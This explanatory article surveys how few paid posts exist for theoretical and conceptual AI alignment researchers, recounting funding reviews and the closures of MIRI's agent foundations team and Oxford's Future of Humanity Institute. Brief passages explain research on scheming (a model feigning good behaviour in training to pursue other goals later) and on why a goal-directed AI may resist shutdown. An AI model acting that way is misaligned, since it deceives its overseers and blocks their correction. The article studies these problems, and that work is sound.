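# The scarcity of paid positions for theoretical and conceptual alignment researchers

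## What theoretical and conceptual researchers do, and how many are paid for it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It gets harder as the systems become more capable, because people can check less of the systems' work. Most alignment research is empirical: researchers train, test or inspect existing models. A much smaller group works with definitions, proofs and arguments, often about systems that nobody has built yet. Few employers have ever paid for this work, and most of them were small nonprofits funded by donations. There were probably a few dozen such positions worldwide in 2025. In mid-2026 a new nonprofit with $160 million started hiring theorists, so any figure for this job market needs a date.

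The case for theory starts from a doubt about whether results on today's models will carry over to later ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), an overview based on its writer's intuitions, says that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, for instance in how well they comply with the written specification of their behaviour, but that the improvement has been too slow for the higher stakes. A theorist would also worry that today's tests cover only what people were able to set and mark, and that a much more capable system might rewrite itself or behave well only under observation. A theorem about agents in general, whatever their hardware or training, would not depend on those tests.

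### The work

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agency, goals, trust and reasoning are for agents that are part of the world they reason about. In this field, an agent is any system that picks actions to bring about some outcome. Textbook decision theory treats the agent as outside the world, as a chess player is outside the board. But a real AI runs on hardware that is part of the world and that it could alter, and it could write the program that replaces it.

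One question that follows, called tiling, is when an agent can build a successor, or rewrite itself, with a guarantee that the new version keeps the same goals. Suppose the agent reasons in a formal system T and accepts a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If the successor also reasons in T, the agent has to prove, inside T, that what T proves is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out, because T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P" only for statements P that T already proves. So the agent could approve only a successor with a weaker system of reasoning, and that successor could approve only a still weaker one. Getting around this, or finding a useful standard of trust looser than proof, is a typical agent foundations problem, and working on it doesn't require a computer.

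Learning theory is the mathematics of what a learning system can learn, from how much data and with what guarantees. A standard measure is regret, R(T), which is the total reward the best available policy would have collected over T rounds minus what the learner collected. If R(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows, the average reward lost per round because the learner had to learn becomes negligible. Many proofs of this kind assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner started with. That assumption fails for an AI acting in the real world, because the world contains the AI itself and much else that is too big to fit inside any of its hypotheses. This raises the question of which guarantees still hold when every hypothesis is wrong.

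The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy works on that question through the learning-theoretic agenda. Its main tool, infra-Bayesianism, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them and is used to find a policy that does well even under the worst distribution in the set. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, the larger aim is a theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs and specifies what it means for two agents to be aligned.

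Singular learning theory, a different branch, uses algebraic geometry to study models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Classical statistics mostly assumes that different settings give different models, which is far from true of neural networks. Researchers ask, for example, whether the geometry of the equivalent settings can predict when a network will switch abruptly during training from one way of doing a task to another. The nonprofit Timaeus works on this through both proofs and experiments, so it is hard to classify as theoretical or empirical.

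Conceptual alignment research clarifies the problem by argument rather than by proof or experiment. Some researchers study scheming. They ask whether a model might behave well in training in order to pursue some other goal later, and under what conditions that would be likely. Others study corrigibility, the property of letting operators correct a system or shut it down. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it will achieve nothing once it is off. These researchers ask whether a system could have preferences that lead it neither to resist shutdown nor to seek it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent with preferences only between courses of events in which it runs for the same length of time. The hope is that such an agent would use no resources to lengthen or shorten its run. Whether anyone could train a useful system to have those preferences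 is a separate question, and partly an experimental one. Arb Research files this work under theory and describes the approach as a mix of maths and philosophy, which seems right. The line between conceptual and theoretical work is not sharp, and several people do both in a single paper.

Theoretical and conceptual research differs from empirical research more in method than in topic. If a network gives a catastrophic output for one input in a billion, an empirical researcher who tries a million random inputs has about one chance in a thousand of seeing it. Cleverer search methods exist, but rare events are still hard to find by sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, wants to estimate their frequency by reasoning from the structure of the network. Arb Research summarises ARC's target as predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. The UK government's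 AI Security Institute has a different theoretical programme, on "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a safety process would meet its specification in the limit, given enough human data, training time and network capacity. The argument for this approach is that full formal verification may be too hard, and that although no real system reaches the limit, such a proof at least strengthens the case for a process that is ordinarily justified by having worked so far.

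An experiment on an existing model usually produces a result within months, even if the result is negative. It can take years to learn whether a definition of trust is useful, and few people are in a position to judge it in the meantime. For example, Arb Research lists only one critic of ARC's agenda and only one of Kosoy's, and both times it is David Matolcsi.

### Who pays

Five kinds of organization pay for this work. Nonprofits employ salaried researchers with money raised from donors. Philanthropic funds give grants to those nonprofits and sometimes directly to individuals; the largest in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Universities pay professors, who often do alignment alongside other research, and some of their students. Governments are a newer source of funding, chiefly the British government through the AI Security Institute and ARIA, its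 agency for high-risk research. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have safety teams that work mostly on the companies' own models. In Arb Research's comparison of five big companies, the safety team made up less than 5% of staff at each.

Even a tiny team may draw on several of these funders. Arb Research lists four for the learning-theoretic agenda (the Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, the AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving) and counts three people working on it.

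The philanthropic money is less independent of the AI industry than the number of different donors suggests. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. Much of the money comes from employees of those companies and from the OpenAI Foundation, and Chen suspects that two other large donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are also heavily invested in AI. Theorists could therefore lose their salaries in such a crash even if they have never worked with commercial models. One person who commented on Chen's draft passed on a 10% estimate of the probability of such a crash from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher.

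In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, a nonprofit that trains alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. For technical research, they strongly preferred "Iterators", people who can quickly run experiments on an agenda somebody else has set. Few theorists fit that description. A majority of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the routine work. But Connectors aren't necessarily theorists, and the prediction doesn't show that the organisations have jobs open for them. When a reader asked how the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up, the reply was that nobody had expressly checked.

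### Counting the posts

The most useful public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, September 2025), which lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety work and estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. (One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers who add up to one.) McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and what it had published and who was involved, then made "an intuitive guess". The 70 organisations total 629 FTEs. Three had closed by 2025, leaving 67 organisations and 604 active FTEs. A separate list of non-technical organisations, mostly in policy and advocacy, adds about 500 FTEs.

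The total at the bottom of McAleese's table is 645, but the rows add up to 629, the figure given in the text. The 645 is probably left over from an earlier version. A commenter noticed that Apart Research had two rows, and McAleese agreed to remove one. The difference is too small to matter for what follows.

McAleese lists three active organisations under agent foundations: CORAL (Kosoy's group), with 2 FTEs; Dovetail Research, with 5; and Orthogonal, with 1. That makes 8 people out of 604, or 1.3%. ARC has its own category, "theoretical AI safety research", and its 4 FTEs bring the total to 12, or 2.0%. Timaeus has 8 FTEs, and Simplex, which studies the mathematical structure of what networks represent, has 2. McAleese lists both under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Counting their staff as theorists brings the total to 22, or 3.6%.

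A more generous count would add PIBBSS and ACS, two interdisciplinary groups with 5 FTEs each, and the single-person entries for ARIA and the researchers Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy. These 13 people don't all work only on theory, but counting them as if they did would bring the total to 35, or 5.8%. For comparison, the same table lists 29 FTEs at Goodfire, an interpretability company that started in 2024, and 50 at the AI Security Institute.

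Agent foundations used to be larger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which closed its agent foundations team in 2024, accounts for 10 FTEs in the table, more than the three surviving groups together. If every organisation is treated as having always been its 2025 size, agent foundations fell from 18 of 522 active FTEs (3.4%) in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025. The direction of this change is much more certain than the percentages, because the assumption, which McAleese also used for the historical curves, is crude and makes early years look too big. A commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this sort of research, against roughly 50 in the model, and McAleese accepted the correction. Because the early years are overstated, the headline growth rate of 21% a year in technical FTEs is probably too low.

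Several commenters thought McAleese's total of 604 undercounted the company teams. The table lists 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind, but one commenter put its safety team at more than 40, and another was surprised that Anthropic's figure was only 40. McAleese had counted teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, and conceded that this leaves out people who do some safety work alongside other work. Another commenter pointed out that McAleese's estimates for past years keep being revised upwards, and thought the true 2025 figure might be 50% to 100% higher. If so, and if the missing people are nearly all empirical researchers, the 8 in agent foundations would be about 0.7% to 0.9% of the field.

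The table also undercounts theorists, because it lists organisations and only a couple of individuals, and so misses most theorists who live on personal grants. Abram Demski, the only person Arb Research names for tiling, has no row. Neither do John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on how concepts form and whether different minds come to share them. If the table missed 20 such people, which seems a lot, the share under the broadest sensible count would rise from 3.6% to 6.7%. The true share in 2025 is therefore uncertain by several times, depending on who counts as a theorist and who counts as working on alignment at all, but it is hard to get a figure as high as 10%.

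Arb Research estimated how many people work on each agenda rather than at each organisation. Its figures are even rougher, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and disclaim expertise in nearly all of the work they reviewed. Most of its estimates for theory agendas are the same wide range.

| Agenda | What it is after | Estimated FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
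| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents and of alignment between them | 3 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety process works in the limit | 5–10 |
| Tiling agents | Self-modification that preserves goals | 1–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Predicting a network's rare behaviour without sampling | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | How concepts form and translate between minds | 1–10 |
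| High-actuation spaces | Inferring goals in a way that does not depend on the hardware | 1–10 |
| Corrigibility (two entries) | Systems that accept correction and shutdown | 1–10 each |
| Agent foundations (general) | Formal accounts of agency, optimisation and decisions | no estimate |
| Evaluations for scheming | Testing whether models covertly pursue their own ends | 30–60 |
| Reverse engineering | Working out the mechanisms inside trained networks | 100–200 |
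| Post-training | Adjusting finished models towards the wanted behaviour | over 500 |

The theory rows add up to between 14 and 73 people, not counting general agent foundations. The upper end is surely too high, because some people are counted more than once: Demski appears under both tiling and agent foundations, and Wentworth and Lorell under both natural abstractions and corrigibility. The range contains the 22 from McAleese's table, and both methods are too loose to expect closer agreement. Even the low estimate for reverse engineering, one empirical agenda among dozens, exceeds the high estimate for all the theory combined.

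Arb Research qualifies the 500 in the last row with "in some sense", because post-training is also how companies make their products pleasant and useful, and critics dispute how much of it is alignment research. That figure is nearly as large as McAleese's total for the entire field, so the denominator depends heavily on which work is counted.

All of these numbers predate the hiring of mid-2026, and nobody seems to have published a newer count that separates theorists from everyone else. More recent estimates are broad. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written in February for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) estimated that only a few thousand people were focused on the most important challenges from AI, a figure that covers much more than technical alignment. When a reader asked about misalignment in particular, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000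 Hours, said the number was "thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on his knowledge of the organisations. 80,000 Hours had commissioned better estimates, but they had not been published. If the field had numbered 2,000 when McAleese counted, the 22 theorists would have been about 1% of it.

The most recent source is Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, dated 2 December 2026. Garg collected the projects offered by four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and sorted them by research theme. The results are a decent guide to what senior researchers want juniors to learn, but they cover training rather than employment. A fellowship project lasts a few months and may not correspond to a salaried post.

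## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute closes its agent foundations team

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was the main employer in agent foundations for about a decade. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. He gave up that assumption, and by about 2003 the institute was working on alignment instead. For most of the next ten years its staff wrote for the public, ran conferences and built a community of people who took the risk from AI seriously. MIRI did not make technical research its main business until 2013, when it took its present name.

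### Hiring for an unusual subject

MIRI had a small budget. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, from around the time Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research grants, put it at about $1 million a year. In 2015 MIRI spent $1.65 million and took in $1.6 million, according to Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That budget would have paid for 9 core researchers, 4 to 8 supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. Assuming $3 million would have paid for the smallest such team, with 13 researchers, this comes to roughly $230,000 a year per researcher. That figure includes support staff and other costs, so researchers' salaries must have been well below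 it.

MIRI was small enough that small sums mattered. Its 2016 fundraiser fell $160,000 short, less than the cost of one researcher, and late donors made up the difference. MIRI still described itself as fairly short of funds and told supporters that donations in December and January would have an especially large effect on hiring in 2017 and 2018.

Finding people was a separate problem, because no university department taught the subject. A computer scientist who reviewed one of MIRI's papers in 2016 guessed that about 20 people in the world could start a similar project straight away. MIRI looked for recruits partly among its own readers. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described a job that combined research with choosing participants for workshops on AI risk, teaching at them, and interviewing candidates for engineering posts. He also ran a programme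 of grants for people to study machine learning for three months, and once toured effective altruism groups and meetups for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex on the East Coast. Open Philanthropy also supported recruitment, and the plans for its 2019 grant included a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships.

MIRI's hiring needs changed over time. In May 2016 it added a second research agenda, on machine learning, and in 2017 its leaders moved their main effort to a new set of projects that needed a lot of engineering. They also made research private by default, because they feared that some results would speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Work on agent foundations continued, but with less of the leaders' attention. Whatever its merits, secrecy must have hurt the researchers' job prospects, since somebody who spends three years on unpublished mathematics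 has little to show the next employer or a grant committee. That is a serious handicap in a field with one main employer.

### Open Philanthropy reads the papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to fund a much larger MIRI. It found the research hard to judge, so it set up a review. The published record shows in unusual detail how a funder assessed this kind of work.

MIRI supplied five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether one more hire would produce anything valuable. Four technical advisers did the internal reviews: Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah, and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. Each of the four written papers was read by two of them. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science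 professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Its programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the advisers and grantmakers then met for a day.

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with tiling, the problem of when an agent can trust its successor's reasoning. HOL is a logic that computers use to check proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that lets HOL reason about a copy of itself, which can reason about a further copy, and so on to any finite depth. Their method assumes that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. Anything the inner copy can prove by assuming there are n of these sets is true if there are n + 1.

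*Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Soares, was about uncertainty in mathematics. Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement probability 1 and every refutable one probability 0, so it can't represent the uncertainty of someone who hasn't done the calculation yet. A sensible reasoner who can't compute the 10^100th digit of π should give the digit 7 a probability of about 1/10. The paper defines a procedure M(n, f) that assigns a probability to the formula f after n steps. These probabilities converge as n grows and, even before then, are consistent with some of the logical relations between formulas.

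*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, studies a related problem, in which a learner predicts the results of computations but receives those results after longer and longer delays. If the nth result takes about exp(n) steps to arrive, a learner at time T has seen only about log T results. No method can then guarantee predictions as good as those of the best forecaster in a set. The paper assumes that one forecaster in the set is already optimal, given what it has seen, and proves that the learner's predictions become as good as that forecaster's.

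The fourth paper was an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy, *Optimal Predictors*. The fifth result, on "logical induction", existed only as a presentation, and MIRI asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the reviews of the three finished papers. Soares's forecasts, which he sent to Open Philanthropy before the reviews came in, are a useful comparison.

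| Paper | Outside reviewers | Advisers on its promise for safety | Soares's forecast for outside reviews (good / middling / bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Favourable: "an important milestone" | One typical, one less promising than usual | 10% / 65% / 25% |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Two lukewarm | No special claim to relevance, or a little worse | 20% / 60% / 20% |
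| *Asymptotic Convergence* | Two unfavourable | No special claim to relevance, or less promising than usual | 8% / 57% / 35% |
| *Optimal Predictors* | Very mixed | Not public | 25% / 35% / 40% |

The outside reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* were the harshest. One found gaps in the main proof and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write them up correctly. The other thought a competent graduate student could reproduce them in a day or two. A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* called MIRI's researchers smart but said they had "no real computer science sensibilities", and complained that the procedure takes doubly exponential time.

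In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) accepted much of this. He agreed with nearly everything in the review that mentioned a day or two. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. The criticism of running time didn't persuade him, because the existing ideals of inductive reasoning can't be computed at all, so even an impractically slow procedure is progress. He also thought the two papers mattered only together. One showed how to respect logical relations between statements, and the other showed how to learn from patterns. The simple ways of doing each turned out to conflict, and logical induction was the attempt to do both.

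The sample looked weak partly because Soares had counted the two papers as one result, while Open Philanthropy counted them as two. A game theory paper he had also proposed, and gave at least a 40% chance of a good review, was apparently left out. A critic later called it a surprising mistake for MIRI to offer technically slight papers when everyone knew that technical quality was in doubt. The criticism seems fair, although Open Philanthropy's preference for newer staff had narrowed MIRI's choice.

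The advisers' objections to the relevance of the work would have applied to better papers too. One expected future AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and prove theorems only when useful, in which case an obstacle specific to proof wouldn't matter much. Another pointed out that a guarantee about a system's behavior in the limit allows it to be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. Soares replied that a rule of thumb approximates something, and that if that thing fails, the rule probably fails too. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it is to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and about whether basic research can change which kind of AI arrives first. Reviews of individual papers could hardly settle either question.

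Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other work it might fund. It compared the reviewed output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, and ten years later every leading AI system is built on deep learning.

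MIRI had warned that outsiders would probably be unimpressed whether or not the research was going well. If so, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence against it. Suppose a lukewarm review was 80% likely if the research was valuable and 90% likely if it wasn't. A funder who started at even odds would still, after reading one, put the chance that it was valuable at 47%. Yudkowsky went further in an email that Soares appended to his reply. He expected the ideas that eventually matter for safety to have cores so simple that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that", and he took a difficult-looking proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, asking professors how hard the results were to get was close to useless. But people could defend bad research the same way, and a funder who accepts this defence has little to go on except the word of people already inside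 the field.

Open Philanthropy noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI, and suggested that deeper understanding might be the reason. The reverse is also possible, since people who find a problem promising are more likely to spend years on it.

In the end it gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It thought any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year could be justified, and chose the one that would best signal its attitude. It gave something mostly for reasons other than the papers, including its own uncertainty, MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem, the chance that the newer machine learning agenda would go better, and the staff time the review had used up. MIRI (2016) announced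 that this money and a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson would help it double its research team again if other donors kept giving. Still, a judgment about five results had left the field with at least four fewer jobs, when it probably had no more than a few dozen people in it.

### One good review, then larger grants

In 2017, sooner than planned, Open Philanthropy decided to give MIRI another grant, of $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and was highly regarded in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was so enthusiastic. Its advisers remained sceptical on balance, but it was now more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. For a bet of that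 kind, one credible reviewer's enthusiasm can reasonably outweigh several others' lack of interest. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI in particular.

MIRI's income from this source more than doubled because one respected person liked one result, which the outside reviewers hadn't seen the year before. This partly vindicates Soares, but it is also alarming for anyone's salary to depend on one reviewer in this way.

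Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in 2020, giving $7.7 million over two years, of which $1.46 million came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI (2020) calculated that, with the rest of the 2019 grant, it would receive $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, which was about 60% of its expected budget and nearly nine times the 2016 figure. Open Philanthropy did not review MIRI's research again for this grant. It saw the pros and cons much as before and set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee. By then MIRI was mainly working on the private research it had begun in 2017, so much of the increase probably didn't go to agent foundations.

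### The team leaves

MIRI's spending peaked in 2020, when its staff was largest. That December, eight months after announcing the grant, Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI began to scale back its alignment research around then. Through 2021 and 2022 it continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for a better plan.

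In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out a strategy that put policy first, above all an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication came second and research third. In a poll the previous autumn, most of MIRI's researchers had expected artificial general intelligence within ten years, with a median estimate of nine. Bourgon thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed fast enough unless governments gave it more time. At least one staff member disagreed, arguing in a dissent published with the strategy that research was MIRI's real advantage in the medium to long term, and that its experience in agent foundations could be applied to frameworks for safety standards.

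Five months later MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Demski, for example, later lived on grants and donations. The timing was bad for anyone looking for another institution, because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an important employer of conceptual researchers, had closed that April.

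Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. As AI advanced, they grew more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time left, and moved on to other priorities. The leadership considered giving the team a different focus, or offering it fiscal sponsorship, under which the team would have run itself while MIRI administered donations earmarked for it, as MIRI already did for the forecasting group AI Impacts. MIRI decided that parting ways made the most sense, and did not explain further why the alternatives were worse. Sponsorship would have cost MIRI little and spared the researchers some administration, so the obvious guess is that either the leaders wanted to end MIRI's ties to work they no longer believed in or the researchers preferred to leave, though neither is certain.

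### Did the money run out?

A lack of money probably did not cause the closure. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and projected $5.6 million for 2024. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and it had run no formal fundraiser since 2019.

Keeping the team would have cost MIRI roughly $1.5–3 million a year, assuming five to ten people at $300,000 each. McAleese estimated 10 full-time equivalents, which may be high, and the $300,000 is Soares's 2016 figure with an allowance for inflation. MIRI expected to spend about $6.75 million in 2025 without the team. With it, the $16 million would have lasted between 1.6 and 1.9 years instead of 2.4, which is below MIRI's two-year target but far from insolvency.

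When MIRI's leaders were making the decision earlier in 2024, they expected reserves to fall below two years' worth by December. Lower spending than planned and a good year on the stock market prevented this, and the team's departure may have accounted for some of the lower spending. In June, the leaders could therefore have believed that MIRI's finances were worse than the December accounts later showed. But MIRI could still have paid the team and chose to spend the money on other work. It was hiring for communications and governance in the same months, and if it had wanted to keep its theorists but couldn't afford them, it would presumably have asked donors for help first.

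The team closed for a different reason than those that usually threaten a small nonprofit. In 2016 the researchers depended on what outside experts thought of their papers, but by 2024 they depended on whether two senior colleagues still believed there was time. The quality of the work seems to have had little to do with the closure. MIRI praised the team's research in the notice announcing its departure, and one employee, speaking personally, later called the team a clear success for its time.

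### What the closure did to the field

Kosoy, whose research MIRI once supported, thinks the damage went beyond the lost jobs. She considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach to alignment. MIRI had been the agenda's best-known advocate, so in her view, when it effectively declared defeat, many people concluded that all similar work was doomed. She thinks its general pessimism also sapped motivation. She argues that if MIRI is right, nothing will help, so people may as well assume it's wrong and ignore it. She credits MIRI with solid contributions, but also accuses it of being something of an echo chamber, of engaging too little with earlier research out of hubris, and of poor organisation.

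Kosoy mostly kept such opinions to herself while she was on MIRI's payroll. She says that MIRI never pressed her to, but that it feels unnerving to criticise whoever pays you. When one employer provides most of the jobs in a field, many of the people best able to criticise it are also on its payroll.

MIRI's leaders could answer that they called the approach too slow, not wrong, and that a halt to frontier AI development, which they now campaign for, would give theorists the time they lack. That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because Soares and Yudkowsky also hold that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence and should first find ways to make themselves smarter. Coming from the founders of the field's main research team, this sounds like a judgment on the research itself. Kosoy responds to the pessimism by arguing that too little is known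 about AI and agency for anyone to be this confident about timelines or anything else.

It is difficult to check whether the closure put off donors and recruits. The drop in McAleese's figures for agent foundations isn't evidence that it did, because the drop only reflects MIRI's own team leaving the payroll. The hiring that began in 2026 shows that some donors were still willing to fund theoretical work.

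MIRI has kept only a small amount of technical alignment research. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025, much of it around the publication of Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and planned to spend roughly $8 million in 2026, including $2.3 million for research, largely on governance. MIRI offered most junior and senior recruits to its communications team $80,000 to $160,000, and invited any national media figure worth $500,000 a year to get in touch. *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) invited applications for eight weeks of full-time work in early 2026 at $1,200 a week. MIRI's *Technical Governance Researcher* listing, on a job board in June 2026, gave a range of $120,000 to $200,000 for an entry-level post in Berkeley. In August MIRI was advertising for a policy adviser.

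## Jobs in conceptual research: the Future of Humanity Institute and AI companies

Philosophers who work on alignment have mostly worked for different employers than the mathematicians at MIRI. Until 2024 the best known of these employers was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. AI companies have since become the most visible employers.

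### Posts at the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI studied questions about humanity's long-term future, and AI was at first only one of its topics. Former staff are the main source on what it was like to work there. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) is an insider's history that he admits is biased. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (November 2024) relies largely on interviews with former staff. The chair of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, declined to comment.

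Bostrom began with three salaried researchers and enough money from the entrepreneur James Martin for three years. Funds were short for a long time, so staff took on work for the income, including a European project on human enhancement and research for the reinsurer Amlin. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Donors gave much more after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the faculty's history. Just before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff, but only some of them worked on alignment, as it also had teams for AI governance, biosecurity and population ethics.

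Research contracts at FHI lasted two or three years. Sandberg explains that firing people is "basically impossible" at Oxford, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates. He guesses that about 30% were offered an extension. Applicants for ordinary posts had often seemed too absorbed in narrow topics, so in 2018 FHI added a Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore. It also began funding Oxford doctoral students whose work was close to its own. Pay had to fit the university's scale, but researchers didn't have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals.

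The university's name mattered because the subject had no standing of its own. Academic funders prefer research with a track record and a home discipline, and FHI had neither when it started. A post at Oxford also let a young philosopher work on superintelligence without appearing to leave academia. FHI's staff valued the connection enough that they were reluctant to leave even after relations with the university had gone bad. But the university limited whom FHI could hire. Appointment panels included outside faculty members, who needed to understand a candidate's work. According to Sandberg, it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from disciplines other than philosophy, and very hard to appoint anyone without a conventional academic career.

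### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, though FHI could occasionally negotiate exceptions. FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. If half of it was left, and a researcher cost £100,000 a year with overheads, that would have paid for about 66 years of one researcher's work. The governance team, FHI's largest, left the university in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the scholars programme, resigned that August. By June 2022 FHI was back to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

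The university said little about why it closed FHI. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It added that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. It told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision was difficult and thanked the team. Bostrom told Ough that the stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI. The university had suspended him in 2023 over a racist email from 1996, then cleared him that August. He says it told him that the affair played no part in the closure.

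Every former staff member whom Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and similar measures were meant to restrict their work. Getting one small grant paid into FHI's account took 308 emails, even after both the funder and the university had approved it. But FHI was also difficult to work with. Its former administrator Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter complained that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics. By the end, FHI had outgrown the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty judged work by journal papers, so it had little reason to spend its administrators' time on such a group. The more conventional Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty,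 was still open in November 2024, so an interest in big questions can't have been the whole problem.

MIRI could have paid its theorists but chose not to. FHI had a donor willing to pay for more researchers, but its host university wouldn't let it hire them. More money would not have saved those jobs unless FHI had also left the university.

### Where the posts are now

Small nonprofits offer some of what FHI did. Forethought, in Oxford, publishes conceptual research on the transition to advanced AI, and the philosopher William MacAskill works there. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in London, studies how to avoid the worst outcomes, such as destructive conflict between powerful AI systems. Robert Long, who led FHI's programme on digital minds, now directs Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have welfare that matters morally. AI welfare is a neighbouring field to alignment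 and draws on the same people. Eleos takes no money from AI companies so that it can criticise them, according to Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters*, though it has evaluated an Anthropic model at the company's request.

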